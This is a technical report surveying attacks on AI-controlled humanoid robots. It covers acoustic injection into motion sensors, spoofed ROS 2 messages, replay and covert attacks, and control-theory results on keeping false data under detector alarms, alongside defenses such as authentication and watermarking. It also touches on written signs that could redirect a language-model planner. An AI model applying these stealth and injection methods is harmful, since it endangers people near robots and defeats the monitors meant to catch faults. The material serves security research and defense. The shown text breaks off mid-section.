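# Attacks on AI-controlled robots through their sensors, signals and control software

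## How a robot turns signals into movement, and where an attacker can interfere

A robot's sensors measure its surroundings and its own posture, while radio and network links carry instructions to it. Software turns these measurements and instructions into motor movements. An attacker who falsifies any of these inputs can change what the robot does, sometimes without touching it.

Attacks that corrupt sensor readings are older than humanoid robots. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) surveys attacks that used sound, light or radio waves against medical devices, drones, hard drives and cameras. Humanoids are harder to protect because they have to keep their balance. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical survey, notes that walking and grasping often run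 on control cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds. A delay of a few seconds, which an office network might tolerate, can make such a robot collapse. Neural networks now do much of the work that engineers used to write out as equations, and the effect of a false reading depends on which kind of software receives it.

### From the sensor to the motor

Suppose a humanoid robot in a kitchen is told to fetch a cup. The robot maker Figure has built a system for such errands, and its *Introducing Helix 02* gives "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups" as a sample instruction. The robot has to find the cup with its cameras, walk to it, and close its fingers with the right force, all while staying upright.

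To stay upright, a robot relies largely on its inertial measurement unit, or IMU, a chip that measures rotation and acceleration. *SoK*, a survey of sensor hardware (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), divides a modern sensor into parts that an IMU also has. A transducer converts the physical motion into a small voltage. Conditioning circuits amplify the voltage, filter out noise and pass it to an analog-to-digital converter, which samples it at intervals and outputs numbers. A communication interface sends the numbers to the robot's computer, and a power supply powers all the parts. Each part has imperfections that an attacker might exploit. For instance, a filter lets through some of what it should block, and a converter can register a very fast oscillation as a slow one.

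The resulting number does not show where the voltage came from. Cryptography can authenticate a message between two digital components, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen stress that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the analog part of the connection. A sensor chip with an encrypted output will also encrypt false readings.

The numbers then go to the state estimator, software that combines many readings into a best guess of the robot's position, tilt and speed. No single sensor supplies all of these. An IMU, for example, measures acceleration, so the robot's forward speed has to be calculated. In the humanoid described in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), the estimator runs on the robot's own computer, as does the neural network that controls the body. Combining sensors gives some protection, since comparing readings can reveal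 an implausible one. This protection fails when an attacker corrupts the sensor that dominates the estimate, a weakness that Xiao and colleagues trace through several studies.

The behavioural model is whatever turns readings and estimates into actions. For the cup, it might output a target angle for each joint of the arm. A joint controller then computes how hard each motor should push. A common rule is

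torque = k₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − k₂ × measured speed,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that the engineers choose. The measured angle comes from proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joints. If k₁ is 100 newton-metres per radian and the measured angle is 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) too small, the rule adds 10 newton-metres of torque that the arm does not need. The arm moves, the sensors measure its new position, and the cycle begins again. This is a closed loop: the robot's actions change its next readings, so errors can shrink from one cycle to the next or grow.

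### Four kinds of behavioural model

The oldest kind is the control law, a formula written by engineers, like the torque rule above. More elaborate versions use a mathematical model of the robot to predict its motion over the next few moments and pick the best command. A learned policy does a similar job with a neural network, usually trained by trial and error in simulation or on recorded demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA model) is a larger network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. The fourth kind, the language-model planner, breaks a task like "fetch a cup" into steps, such as walking to the cupboard and opening it, and leaves other software to carry out each step and move the joints.

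| Behavioural model | What it reads | What it outputs | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control law | Joint angles and speeds, estimated tilt and velocity | Motor torques or similar commands | Typically 500 to 1,000 times a second |
| Learned policy | Joint angles and speeds, tilt, a motion command; sometimes images or the position of an object | Joint targets, or commands for a lower layer | Often 10 to 100 times a second, in some systems up to 1,000 |
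| VLA model | Camera images, an instruction, often proprioception | Movements, or goals for a faster layer | Slow layer about 10 times a second or less; fast layer up to 200 |
| Language-model planner | An instruction, images or a description of the scene, earlier steps | A list of steps, program code or calls to ready-made skills | Once per task or per step |

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on large pretrained models, divides the work into a chain of three functions. A planning module G computes a plan from the instruction and the observations. A policy module Π computes an action from the observations and the plan, and a control module K turns the action into motor commands that respect the robot's current state. A language-model planner serves as G. A VLA model replaces both G and Π, which matters for security because there may be no written plan for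 a person or a program to check.

Current humanoids stack several of these models. In *LeVERB* (2025), a vision-language layer runs at 10 hertz (cycles per second), and a learned policy below it sets joint positions at 50 hertz. *DemoHLM* (2025) runs a 10-hertz manipulation policy above a 50-hertz body controller. The manipulation policy receives joint measurements, the torso's roll and pitch, and an estimate of the target object's position relative to the camera, but no raw images. *HEX* (2026) uses a VLA model to move the arms and hands directly, while a separate learned controller handles the legs and balance.

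The way a robot's control layers are stacked determines how far a false reading travels. *WB-WAM* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid with dexterous hands. Its upper model takes a camera image, the instruction and the robot's posture and predicts 32 steps of movement. The robot carries out the first 20 steps at 20 hertz before the model processes a new image, so one bad image can affect a full second of motion. Meanwhile, a tracking policy corrects the body 50 times a second using new measurements of the robot's state. The hand targets bypass this policy and are sent directly as joint commands, so in this design an error in the image would reach the fingers more directly than the legs.

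Figure's robot has three layers. The top layer interprets scenes and language. Figure's *Helix*, which describes an earlier version, reports that this layer ran at 7 to 9 hertz. In the newer system, the middle layer uses head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and proprioception to set joint targets 200 times a second. The bottom layer, a network of 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and runs at 1,000 hertz. Its only inputs besides those targets are joint state and the motion of the robot's base. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, a misleading picture on a wall can affect the balance layer only through the targets set by the middle layer, whereas a corrupted motion sensor could affect it directly.

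### Four places to interfere

A robot may drop a cup because its camera was blinded, its plan was wrong or its motor command was damaged, and the result looks much the same in each case. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies an attack by which of twelve boundaries it crosses first, and records the later effects separately. Comparing what an attacker needs requires distinguishing only four places where the attacker can interfere.

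An attacker can exploit **the sensor's physics** by using sound, light or radio energy to make a sensor or its wiring output something false. This is called signal injection. It requires no password or network connection, but it does require suitable equipment and a physical path to the sensor. In the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, many radio attacks worked only within about 10 centimetres, while a laser reached a microphone from 25 metres. Most of these studies assume that the attacker cannot handle the victim's device but can practise on an identical one beforehand. That assumption is reasonable for a mass-produced robot but less so for a custom-built one.

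**Scene manipulation** changes the robot's surroundings, so a sensor that works perfectly can still deliver harmful input. Examples are a sign beside the cupboard and an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err. The attacker needs to get the object into the robot's view, and making a good patch may also require knowledge of the model. White-box attacks use the model's internals, while black-box attacks work without them. Liu and colleagues treat signs and patches separately, assigning readable signs to the environment and counting patches as corrupted perception. Their reason is that defending against a patch requires a more robust vision model, whereas a sign raises a question of authority, since the robot may read the words correctly and should still not obey them.

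**The message channels.** A robot's parts exchange messages, and some of those parts may sit outside its body. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), a workstation sends movement commands 20 times a second over an Ethernet cable to a controller on the robot. The system in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* streams reference motions over Wi-Fi at 50 hertz. An attacker must be on the network or within radio range and, if the link is protected, must have valid credentials or a way around them. Typed and spoken instructions are also message channels, since the robot treats them as orders.

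Many robots pass these messages through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. ROS 2 is middleware, software that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux and carries data between programs. Each program, or node, publishes messages under a named topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. For example, a camera driver publishes images, and a walking controller subscribes to velocity commands. Nodes find one another automatically over the network, usually through a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service), so an engineer can add a camera without rewriting the other programs. An attacker's laptop on the same network can join just as easily and publish its own velocity commands, unless the operator has switched on the optional security features.

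Surve and colleagues find that default middleware settings often favour convenience over security. They also cite work by Lauser and colleagues in which attackers could replay old messages even with DDS encryption on. Still, the remedies are best understood here, because authentication, encryption and freshness checks can protect a digital message, and nothing comparable can protect the analog voltage in a sensor.

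**The computer itself.** The last route is to change the software, its stored settings or the weights of a neural network. An attacker can do this through a debug port, an exploitable bug, a compromised update or a poisoned component from a supplier. Sometimes running another program on the same machine is enough to interfere. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a small research humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, whose balance loop had to run 1,000 times a second. Competition for the processor made the loop miss its deadlines, which was enough to make the robot fall without false sensor readings.

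Researchers have studied some of these places more than others. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve perception and sensors, 29 involve the interface through which a model issues actions, and only 4 involve the robot's estimate of its own state and surroundings. Some records count in more than one category. Liu and colleagues caution that such counts measure research attention, not danger. Their collection also focuses on robots with large pretrained models, so it leaves out much of the older work on conventional machines.

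### What to call these attacks

"Analog hacking" has no settled technical meaning. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen collected terms from the literature, including injection, intentional interference, non-linearity and spoofing, but "analog hacking" is not among them. They chose the term "out-of-band signal injection" for an attack that uses an interface not meant for communication to make a digital value differ from the true physical quantity. "Out-of-band" means that the signal lies outside what the sensor is supposed to respond to, as when ultrasound enters a microphone built for speech. Fu and Xu had proposed "transduction attack" for attacks on the physics of a sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen did not adopt that name, partly because it obscures attacks on the wiring between the sensor and the computer.

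Their own term still causes confusion. Xiao and colleagues complain that some authors take "band" to mean a range of frequencies and others a communication channel, and they offer a new definition in terms of energy conversion. Both surveys exclude false laser pulses aimed at a lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser light, because a lidar is built to receive such pulses. Here, "signal injection" covers both signals that a sensor is built to receive and those it is not, because the distinction matters little for the robot's behaviour.

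### How much the attacker can choose

Existing classifications describe the robot's resulting behaviour in less detail. Xiao and colleagues sort attackers' goals into making a sensor unusable, making it output false values and extracting private information. With false values, an attacker could achieve anything from making the robot lean slightly to fully controlling its walk. Even perfect control of a reading may not give control of the robot, because the estimator and the behavioural model lie between the reading and the movement. To compare studies, this report introduces the following four-level scale of leverage, which the surveys do not use.

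At the *disruption* level, the attacker makes the robot fail but does not choose how. For example, missed deadlines made the ROBOTIS OP3 fall but did not determine where it landed.

*Bias* means the attacker pushes the behaviour in a chosen direction without controlling how large the change is or where it ends. Suppose an attacker adds a constant error to the tilt reading, which makes the cup-fetching humanoid lean left and drift that way as it walks. The attacker chose the direction, but how far the robot drifts depends on its controller, the floor and any other sensors that correct the error.

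With *steering*, the attacker chooses the motion or target within some range. An attacker who watches the same robot and keeps adjusting a false velocity reading might guide it to the table instead of the sink. The robot would still be doing its errand, and the attacker could not make it put down the cup and open a drawer.

At the highest level, *command*, the attacker issues orders that the robot carries out as its own. Surve and colleagues cite a scan by DeMarinis and colleagues that found more than 100 ROS systems exposed on the public internet, through which outsiders could control robots with basic velocity commands.

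The level of an attack depends on the robot it targets. The same false tilt reading might topple one humanoid and only make another drift, because their behavioural models respond differently. The scale also does not measure harm. An attack that makes a heavy robot fall on someone counts only as disruption, but it can injure that person far worse than one that makes a robot obey a stranger's order to raise its arm.

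## What control theory says about the harm false measurements can do

A state estimator predicts what each sensor should read next, and software can raise an alarm when a real reading differs too much from the prediction. Control theorists have studied how much harm an attacker can do without triggering that alarm. Their theorems show which errors a robot could catch by checking its own readings and which would escape even a perfect check. Because the theorems concern simplified machines, they do not show that anyone can attack a particular robot.

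### The model, the estimator and the alarm

Most of this work describes a machine with two equations. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, write them as

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the state at time step k, a list of numbers such as the robot's position, tilt and speed. The commands are u(k) and the sensor readings are y(k). The matrix A describes how the state changes without any commands, B describes how commands change it, and C describes how the state produces the readings. The random term w(k) stands for disturbances such as a bump in the floor, and the random term v(k) stands for sensor noise.

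The estimator uses the same equations to maintain its own version of the state, x̂(k). It subtracts the predicted readings from the real ones, which gives the residual r(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k). It then uses the residual to correct its next prediction:

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + K·r(k)

The gain K sets how far an unexpected reading moves the estimate. A Kalman filter, the best-known estimator of this kind, uses the gain that minimizes the average squared error for the expected noise.

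A common alarm, the chi-squared detector, squares the residuals, gives less weight to those that are normally noisy, and adds them up. It goes off when the total passes a threshold. Other detectors add up the totals from several recent steps. The threshold cannot be zero or very low, because noise in genuine readings would then cause constant false alarms.

A stealthy attack keeps the residual below the threshold. Random noise makes this impossible to guarantee at every step, so Jovanov and Pajic call an attack stealthy if it raises the chance of an alarm by no more than a small amount. They prove that, for the chi-squared detector, this condition is equivalent to limiting how far the attack shifts the residual. A simple example can therefore leave out the noise and keep only the limit on the residual.

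### How a small residual can hide a large error

Take a machine whose state is one number, measured directly by one sensor. The estimation error e(k) is the true state minus the estimated state. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the machine's equation gives

e(k+1) = a·e(k) − K·r(k)

where a is the one-number version of the matrix A. Suppose K is 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 0.1. An attacker who keeps the residual exactly at the threshold pushes the error by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 at every step. What happens next depends on a.

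| Value of a | Comparable motion | Size of error after 10 steps | Size of error after 50 steps | False signal needed after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Damped motion | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Position drift | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | A balancing body | 0.32 | about 23 | about 23 |

With a = 0.9, a tenth of the error disappears at each step, much as an error in the speed of a cart fades through friction. When the error reaches 0.2, the machine removes 0.02 per step, which is as much as the attacker adds, so the error never exceeds 0.2.

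With a = 1, nothing removes the error. Position behaves this way because no force pulls a robot back when it is a metre from where it should be. If the numbers are in metres, the estimate is wrong by a metre after 50 steps, although no residual exceeded 10 centimetres. A controller that keeps the estimated position on its target will have moved the real robot a metre away from that target.

With a = 1.1, the error grows by a tenth at each step, much as an unsupported body leans further and further. When a weight is balanced on a one-metre rod, a small lean grows by about a tenth every 0.03 seconds, so 50 steps would take about a second and a half. If the numbers are degrees, the controller's estimate would show the robot upright while it leans by 23 degrees.

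The three cases also differ in how much the attacker can control. With a = 1, the attacker can reverse the error by reversing the sign of the residual, or freeze it by letting the residual return to zero. This counts as steering on the scale of leverage, at up to 0.02 per step. With a = 1.1, the attacker can choose which way the body leans but not where the lean stops, because once the error passes 0.2 it grows by more than 0.02 per step, and the attacker cannot offset that without triggering the alarm.

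The command u(k) cancels out of the error equation because the machine and the estimator both receive it. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, conclude that the choice of linear controller does not affect how well such an attack can be hidden. In this theory, then, the behavioural model determines what the robot does with a false estimate, but not how large the error in that estimate can become. This result depends on the equations being linear.

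The attack has a practical limit that the word "stealthy" tends to obscure. If the attacker adds a false signal d(k) to the reading, the residual is r(k) = e(k) + d(k), so the signal has to be

d(k) = r(k) − e(k)

To keep the residual small, the attacker has to cancel an ever larger error, so the false signal must grow with that error. An attacker who can falsify a sensor only within a range can therefore hide only a limited error. If the false signal cannot exceed 0.5, the hidden error cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, whatever the value of a. Whether these results apply to a gyroscope attacked with sound depends on how far and how precisely the sound can shift its output.

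### When the hidden error has no limit

In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise a linear system that uses a Kalman filter while evading its failure detector. According to Mo's web page for the paper, the published proof of one theorem was wrong, but the theorem itself is correct.

In Jovanov and Pajic's version, the hidden error can grow without limit if and only if three conditions hold. First, the machine must have a pattern of motion that does not die out. This means the matrix A has an eigenvector v whose eigenvalue λ has a size of 1 or more, where λ is the factor that multiplies a state along v at each step. Second, the attacker must control every sensor that responds to this pattern, meaning every sensor with a nonzero entry in Cv. Third, the attacker must be able to use the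 false readings to push the estimation error into the pattern.

In the example, λ equals a, so the cases a = 1 and a = 1.1 meet the condition and a = 0.9 does not. Both dangerous cases matter for a humanoid, since its position drifts and its upright posture is unstable.

The condition also suggests that a designer can defend a robot without protecting every sensor, as long as each persistent pattern affects at least one protected sensor. For instance, an attacker who falsifies a robot's wheel or leg measurements cannot hide a growing position error if the robot has a protected camera that recognises fixed landmarks.

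Authenticating even some sensor messages limits the error a stealthy attacker can cause. Authenticating all of them can overload a small network, so Jovanov and Pajic studied systems that do it only some of the time. During an authenticated step the attacker cannot add anything to the measurement, so d(k) is zero and the residual equals the error. In the example with a = 1, an error of 1.0 would then produce a residual ten times the threshold. With one authenticated reading every 20 steps, a stealthy attacker would have to bring the error back to 0.1 for each of those readings and could never raise it above 0.3. Larger systems may need several authenticated steps in a row, but Jovanov and Pajic prove that the hidden error stays bounded. In three automotive case studies, they kept control satisfactory while authenticating less than 10% of messages. Like encryption, authentication protects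 the message but not the analog measurement behind it.

A bound may also be too loose to be useful. Other researchers have studied how much damage an attacker can do for a given risk of detection. *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* (Bai and Gupta) analyses a system whose state is a single number, with one sensor whose entire output the attacker can replace. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) derives attacks that balance damage against detectability, and compares attacks fixed in advance with attacks that adapt to what the attacker observes.

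### Why half the sensors is the limit

An alarm only signals that something is wrong. To continue safely, the robot also has to work out which readings to trust and determine its true state from them.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied when a robot's state can be recovered despite false measurements. In their model, an attacker can make up to q of the robot's p sensors output anything. The defender knows p, q and the equations of motion, but not which sensors the attacker has chosen. Recovery is impossible unless q is less than half of p.

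Their exact condition is stricter than a head count. Let z be any nonzero difference between two possible starting states. Over T time steps, this difference shows up in the readings as Cz, CAz and so on up to CA^(T−1)z. Write supp for the set of sensors whose entry is not zero. Recovery from any q corrupted sensors is possible exactly when

supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z) contains more than 2q sensors, for every nonzero z.

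In other words, any two states that the robot might confuse must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Equivalently, the sensors left after removing any 2q must still determine the state.

For the proof, suppose two states, "upright" and "leaning", produce different readings on only two sensors, A and B, and the attacker can corrupt either one, but not both. If the robot is upright, the attacker can make A report a lean. If the robot is leaning, the attacker can make B report that it is upright. In both cases A reports a lean and B does not, so no algorithm can tell the two states apart. With a third sensor that also registers the lean, two correct readings would outnumber the false one.

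Fawzi and colleagues show that the maximum is p/2 − 1, rounded up, for almost all choices of A and C in the mathematical sense. That is one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and two out of five. A real robot may well be an exception, because engineers choose each sensor for a particular job. A robot might have 30 joint sensors, but if only its gyroscope and camera measure which way it is facing, it cannot recover its heading from an attack on either one, because it can detect that the two disagree but cannot determine which is right.

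Recovery can also take a lot of computation. The best possible method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data, which is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation that works under stricter conditions.

Their result assumes no noise. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, extended the approach to noisy systems by running Kalman filters on different subsets of sensors and searching for a reliable subset. They derived the best achievable error for a given number of attacked sensors. Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, found that when the attacker exceeds that number, the hidden error of this type of estimator can become unbounded even if the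 machine is stable. An estimator that resists a few corrupted sensors can therefore fail in cases where Mo and Sinopoli's condition would rule out an unbounded error for an ordinary Kalman filter.

*A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (2016) proposes relaxing the requirement by changing the system's dynamics over time in a way the attacker does not know. If the system has no noise, it is then enough that the remaining sensors determine the state after any q sensors are removed, rather than any 2q.

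None of this helps a robot that depends on a single IMU to measure its tilt. With p = 1, the formula gives 1/2 − 1, which rounds up to zero, so the robot cannot recover from even one corrupted sensor. The moving-target method does not help either, because removing the only sensor leaves no tilt measurement. Counting an IMU's axes as separate sensors is reasonable for a fault in one axis. It is less convincing for an attack, because the axes share a chip, a power supply and a data connection, so an attacker may be able to corrupt several at once. A second IMU of the same model beside the first has a similar weakness.

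A humanoid has other evidence of its tilt. If its feet are flat on a level floor, the angles of its leg joints show how far the body leans, and a camera can compare the scene with the expected horizon. With three independent sources, the robot could overrule one that disagreed with the other two. But the joint angles stop being reliable when a foot slips or leaves the ground, and the balance software may not receive the camera images. The robot's protection therefore depends on how many independent measurements of tilt reach the estimator at that moment, which can be fewer than its number of sensors suggests.

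### Replay attacks and watermarks

An attacker needs a good model of the robot to hide a growing error, but not to carry out a replay attack. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and later sends them to the controller in place of the current ones. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* points out that the attacker does not need to know the system for this. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) compare attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, what data they can read and what they can alter. A replay attack requires reading and altering the sensor data, but hardly any knowledge of the system.

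The recording does not trigger the alarm because it came from the same machine in normal operation. Replay works best when the robot is doing what it did during the recording, such as standing still. If the controller orders a step and the replayed readings show no movement, the residual will rise. Some controllers can also cause replay to fail. Khazraei and Pajic (2023) note in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* that earlier work proved replay stealthy against the chi-squared detector only for some linear controllers.

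Replaying old sensor readings conceals what the robot is doing. This may be enough to disrupt a standing humanoid and make it fall, because the balance controller no longer receives the readings it needs to correct a lean. To choose where the robot goes, the attacker would also need to push it or alter its commands.

Watermarking is the standard defense against replayed sensor readings. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks whether the readings contain the expected response. For example, a robot might shift its hips by a fraction of a degree in a random pattern. Replayed IMU readings would reflect an old pattern instead of the current one, so the residual would grow.

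The extra movement used to catch attacks makes control slightly worse all the time, even if no attack ever comes. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, developed a way to find the best compromise between detection and control performance while the system is still learning its own parameters, and proved that the method converges to the optimal design. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) adapts watermarking to machines that move continuously but have digital controllers, and uses a quadrotor drone as an example. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) creates the random variation by feeding back the measured state after random delays.

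Miao and colleagues prove that adding a random command as a watermark cannot increase the chance of detecting a stealthy signal that the attacker adds to live readings, at least in a linear system with a Kalman filter and a chi-squared detector. This is because the readings still contain the real response to the watermark. The researchers instead propose having the sensors scramble their readings by multiplying them by a secret matrix, and having the estimator reverse the multiplication. If an attacker who does not know the matrix adds a signal to the scrambled readings, the reversal distorts that signal, and with a suitable matrix this makes the residual grow. Like authentication, the scheme protects only the data link, since it relies on the readings being genuine before they are scrambled.

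### Hidden attacks through the commands

An attacker can also leave the sensors alone and add false commands. The sensors would normally register the resulting motion, but in some machines a suitable sequence of commands can cause motion without changing any reading. Engineers call such motions the zero dynamics because the output stays at zero while the state changes.

As an example, suppose a reading depends on the last two commands:

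y(k) = u(k−1) − 1.2·u(k−2)

The attacker adds 0.01 to one command, 0.012 to the next and 0.0144 to the one after, multiplying by 1.2 each time. The first addition shifts the reading by 0.01, but after that each addition cancels the remaining effect of the one before it. Fifty steps later the added command has reached about 91, and the reading still looks normal. A real motor would hit its limits before that, and the cancellation would stop.

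In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) prove that an attack on their linear model is undetectable if and only if it excites only the zero dynamics. Their definition covers attacks on the readings as well as on the state. In one of their examples, an attacker steals water from a reservoir in a simulated water network.

*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) notes that the basic attack requires an exact model of the machine. In the example, if the attacker multiplied by 1.25 instead of 1.2, the residual would exceed 0.1 after about 25 steps. Researchers later designed a version that needs only an approximate model, so the attacker's uncertainty about the model is not a complete defence.

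Defenders can expose these attacks by adding a system whose output the false commands will change. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) adds an auxiliary system designed to have no zero dynamics, so the false commands change its output even when the machine's own readings stay the same. Extra sensors can also help reveal an attack. For example, a seven-joint robot arm can swing its elbow while its hand stays still. A monitor that tracks only the hand would miss this, but a sensor in each joint would detect it. Most robots measure their own joints, so they probably leave less room for hidden changes than a large water or power network with few sensors.

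An attacker who controls both commands and readings can do more. In a covert attack, the attacker adds commands, calculates how the robot will respond to them, and subtracts that response from the readings, so the readings match the controller's original commands. With a perfect model of the robot, the attacker could choose its motion within its physical limits, which amounts to at least steering it. But anyone with that much access to the command channel could already command the robot, so falsifying the readings mainly serves to hide the attack.

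### What the theorems assume

The results above mostly assume linear equations, a model known to both attacker and defender, and noise that is either random with known statistics or limited to a known size. A humanoid fits these assumptions only roughly. Linear equations can describe small movements around a standing posture, but not a fall, and the equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground.

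These simplifications can make the theorems understate or overstate the danger. An alarm based on a poor model needs a higher threshold, which lets an attacker falsify measurements further without triggering it. But the attacker in the theorems usually knows the full system and can calculate the false signal in real time, which few real attackers could do with a moving robot. A bound on the harm such an attacker can do is therefore reassuring if the model fits, but a proof that an attack exists doesn't establish that anyone could carry it out.

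In a 2023 paper, Khazraei and Pajic drop the linear assumption. They consider an attacker who can falsify all the sensors and, in the strongest version, knows the machine's equations, its exact state and its commands. They ask whether any detector could do noticeably better than guessing.

At each step, the attack replaces the robot's real readings with those of a fictitious robot. The attacker starts with a tiny difference between the real and fictitious states, then calculates how the robot's own dynamics would make that difference grow. The controller keeps the fictitious robot on course, so the false readings become almost indistinguishable from those of normal operation, while the real robot moves further off course.

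The attack works if the machine is unstable by itself but stable with its controller. Small initial differences must grow when the same commands go to the uncontrolled machine, and must shrink exponentially when the controller is active. Balancing robots are designed to behave roughly this way. Good control makes the attack harder to detect because it quickly brings the fictitious robot back to normal. The attack also depends on noise, since without any, a detector could in theory notice the smallest change.

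The theorem shows that an attacker can cause a large deviation, but not that the attacker can choose where the machine ends up. The attacker picks the small initial difference, and the machine's instability then determines how it grows. For a balancing robot, this supports the claim that an attacker could bias or disrupt its motion, but does not establish that the attacker could steer it.

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, treat a stealthy attack as a game between an attacker and a controller, and use many random simulations to calculate a strategy for each. In a navigation problem with a simple wheeled vehicle, the attacker covertly drives the vehicle into unsafe areas, and the controller's strategy reduces the damage. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) analyses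 which states a noisy nonlinear system can reach under such an attack. It assumes that the functions describing the machine and the controller are smooth, so it does not cover the sudden impact of a foot on the floor.

The theory partly covers learned controllers. Khazraei and Pajic allow almost any controller that calculates commands from readings and an internal memory, and many neural networks have that form. But applying the theorem to a learned walking policy requires a proof that the robot and policy together make small differences shrink, and engineers rarely have such a proof for a large network. The theory is harder to apply to camera-driven models, because a residual detector for a VLA model would need to predict each image, including the furniture, the lighting and any people in view, from the robot's estimated state. A language-model planner adds another difficulty, because a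 false sentence in its input may change the robot's goal without making any physical measurement look wrong.

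## Laboratory tests of motion sensors attacked with sound

Sound from a loudspeaker can make a motion sensor register movement that never happened. Most of the consumer accelerometers and gyroscopes that researchers have tested this way gave false readings, and in many cases the researchers could roughly choose the readings. The theorems on hidden errors assume a more capable attacker, one who can set a sensor's output precisely at every step. Sound can shift a reading a long way, but the attacker has to be close, know the sensor model and usually keep adjusting the tone.

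### How sound moves the sensing mass

The IMUs in these tests are MEMS chips (micro-electro-mechanical systems), which have microscopic moving parts. A MEMS accelerometer contains a small mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind, and a circuit measures how far it has moved. If m is the mass and k the stiffness of the springs, then

displacement = acceleration × m/k

natural frequency = (1/2π) × √(k/m)

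The natural frequency is the rate at which the mass vibrates after being knocked. A mass with a natural frequency of 10,000 hertz moves only about 2.5 nanometres under the Earth's gravity, so the circuit has to respond to very small movements.

Sound is a pressure wave that pushes on whatever it meets. Most sounds barely move the sensor's mass, but a tone near the mass's natural frequency causes resonance, in which the pushes keep time with the mass's swing and add up, so the vibration grows.

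A gyroscope chip measures rotation with a mass that vibrates along a line. When the chip turns, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways with an acceleration of 2 × rotation rate × speed of the mass, and a circuit measures the sideways movement. Sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency can cause the same movement when the chip isn't turning.

*Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports that accelerometers typically resonate at several thousand hertz and gyroscopes above 19,000 hertz. People nearby would therefore usually hear an attack on an accelerometer, but most adults would not hear one on a gyroscope.

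### Clipping and aliasing

The vibrating mass produces an electrical wave with the same frequency as the sound. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, model the result as a simple sum:

measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × cos(2πFt + φ)

where F is the frequency of the tone, A the strength of its effect and φ its phase, meaning the point in the cycle at which it starts. To check this, they shook an accelerometer while playing a tone at it, and the output was the sum of the two.

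Two faults can turn the added wave into a slower signal that gets into the sensor's readings. Without these faults, the wave should be harmless. It averages zero and is much faster than any movement the sensor is meant to measure, so a low-pass filter, a circuit that blocks fast signals, should remove it before the analog-to-digital converter takes its readings.

Clipping happens when the signal exceeds the amplifier's maximum output voltage. If a wave that should swing between −1 and +1 volt is cut off at +0.5 volt, its average drops from 0 to about −0.11 volts. The filter removes the fast oscillation but leaves this average, so a motionless sensor registers a steady acceleration. A louder tone produces a larger offset, so the attacker can shape the reading by changing the volume.

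Aliasing happens in the converter, when the filter has let some of the fast wave through. Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings a second and the tone is 10,000 hertz. The wave completes exactly 100 cycles between readings, so every reading catches it at the same point and the output is constant. At 10,001 hertz, each reading catches the wave a hundredth of a cycle later than the last, and the readings trace out a slow wave of 1 hertz. In general,

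apparent frequency = F − n × sampling rate

where n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. In the example n is 100.

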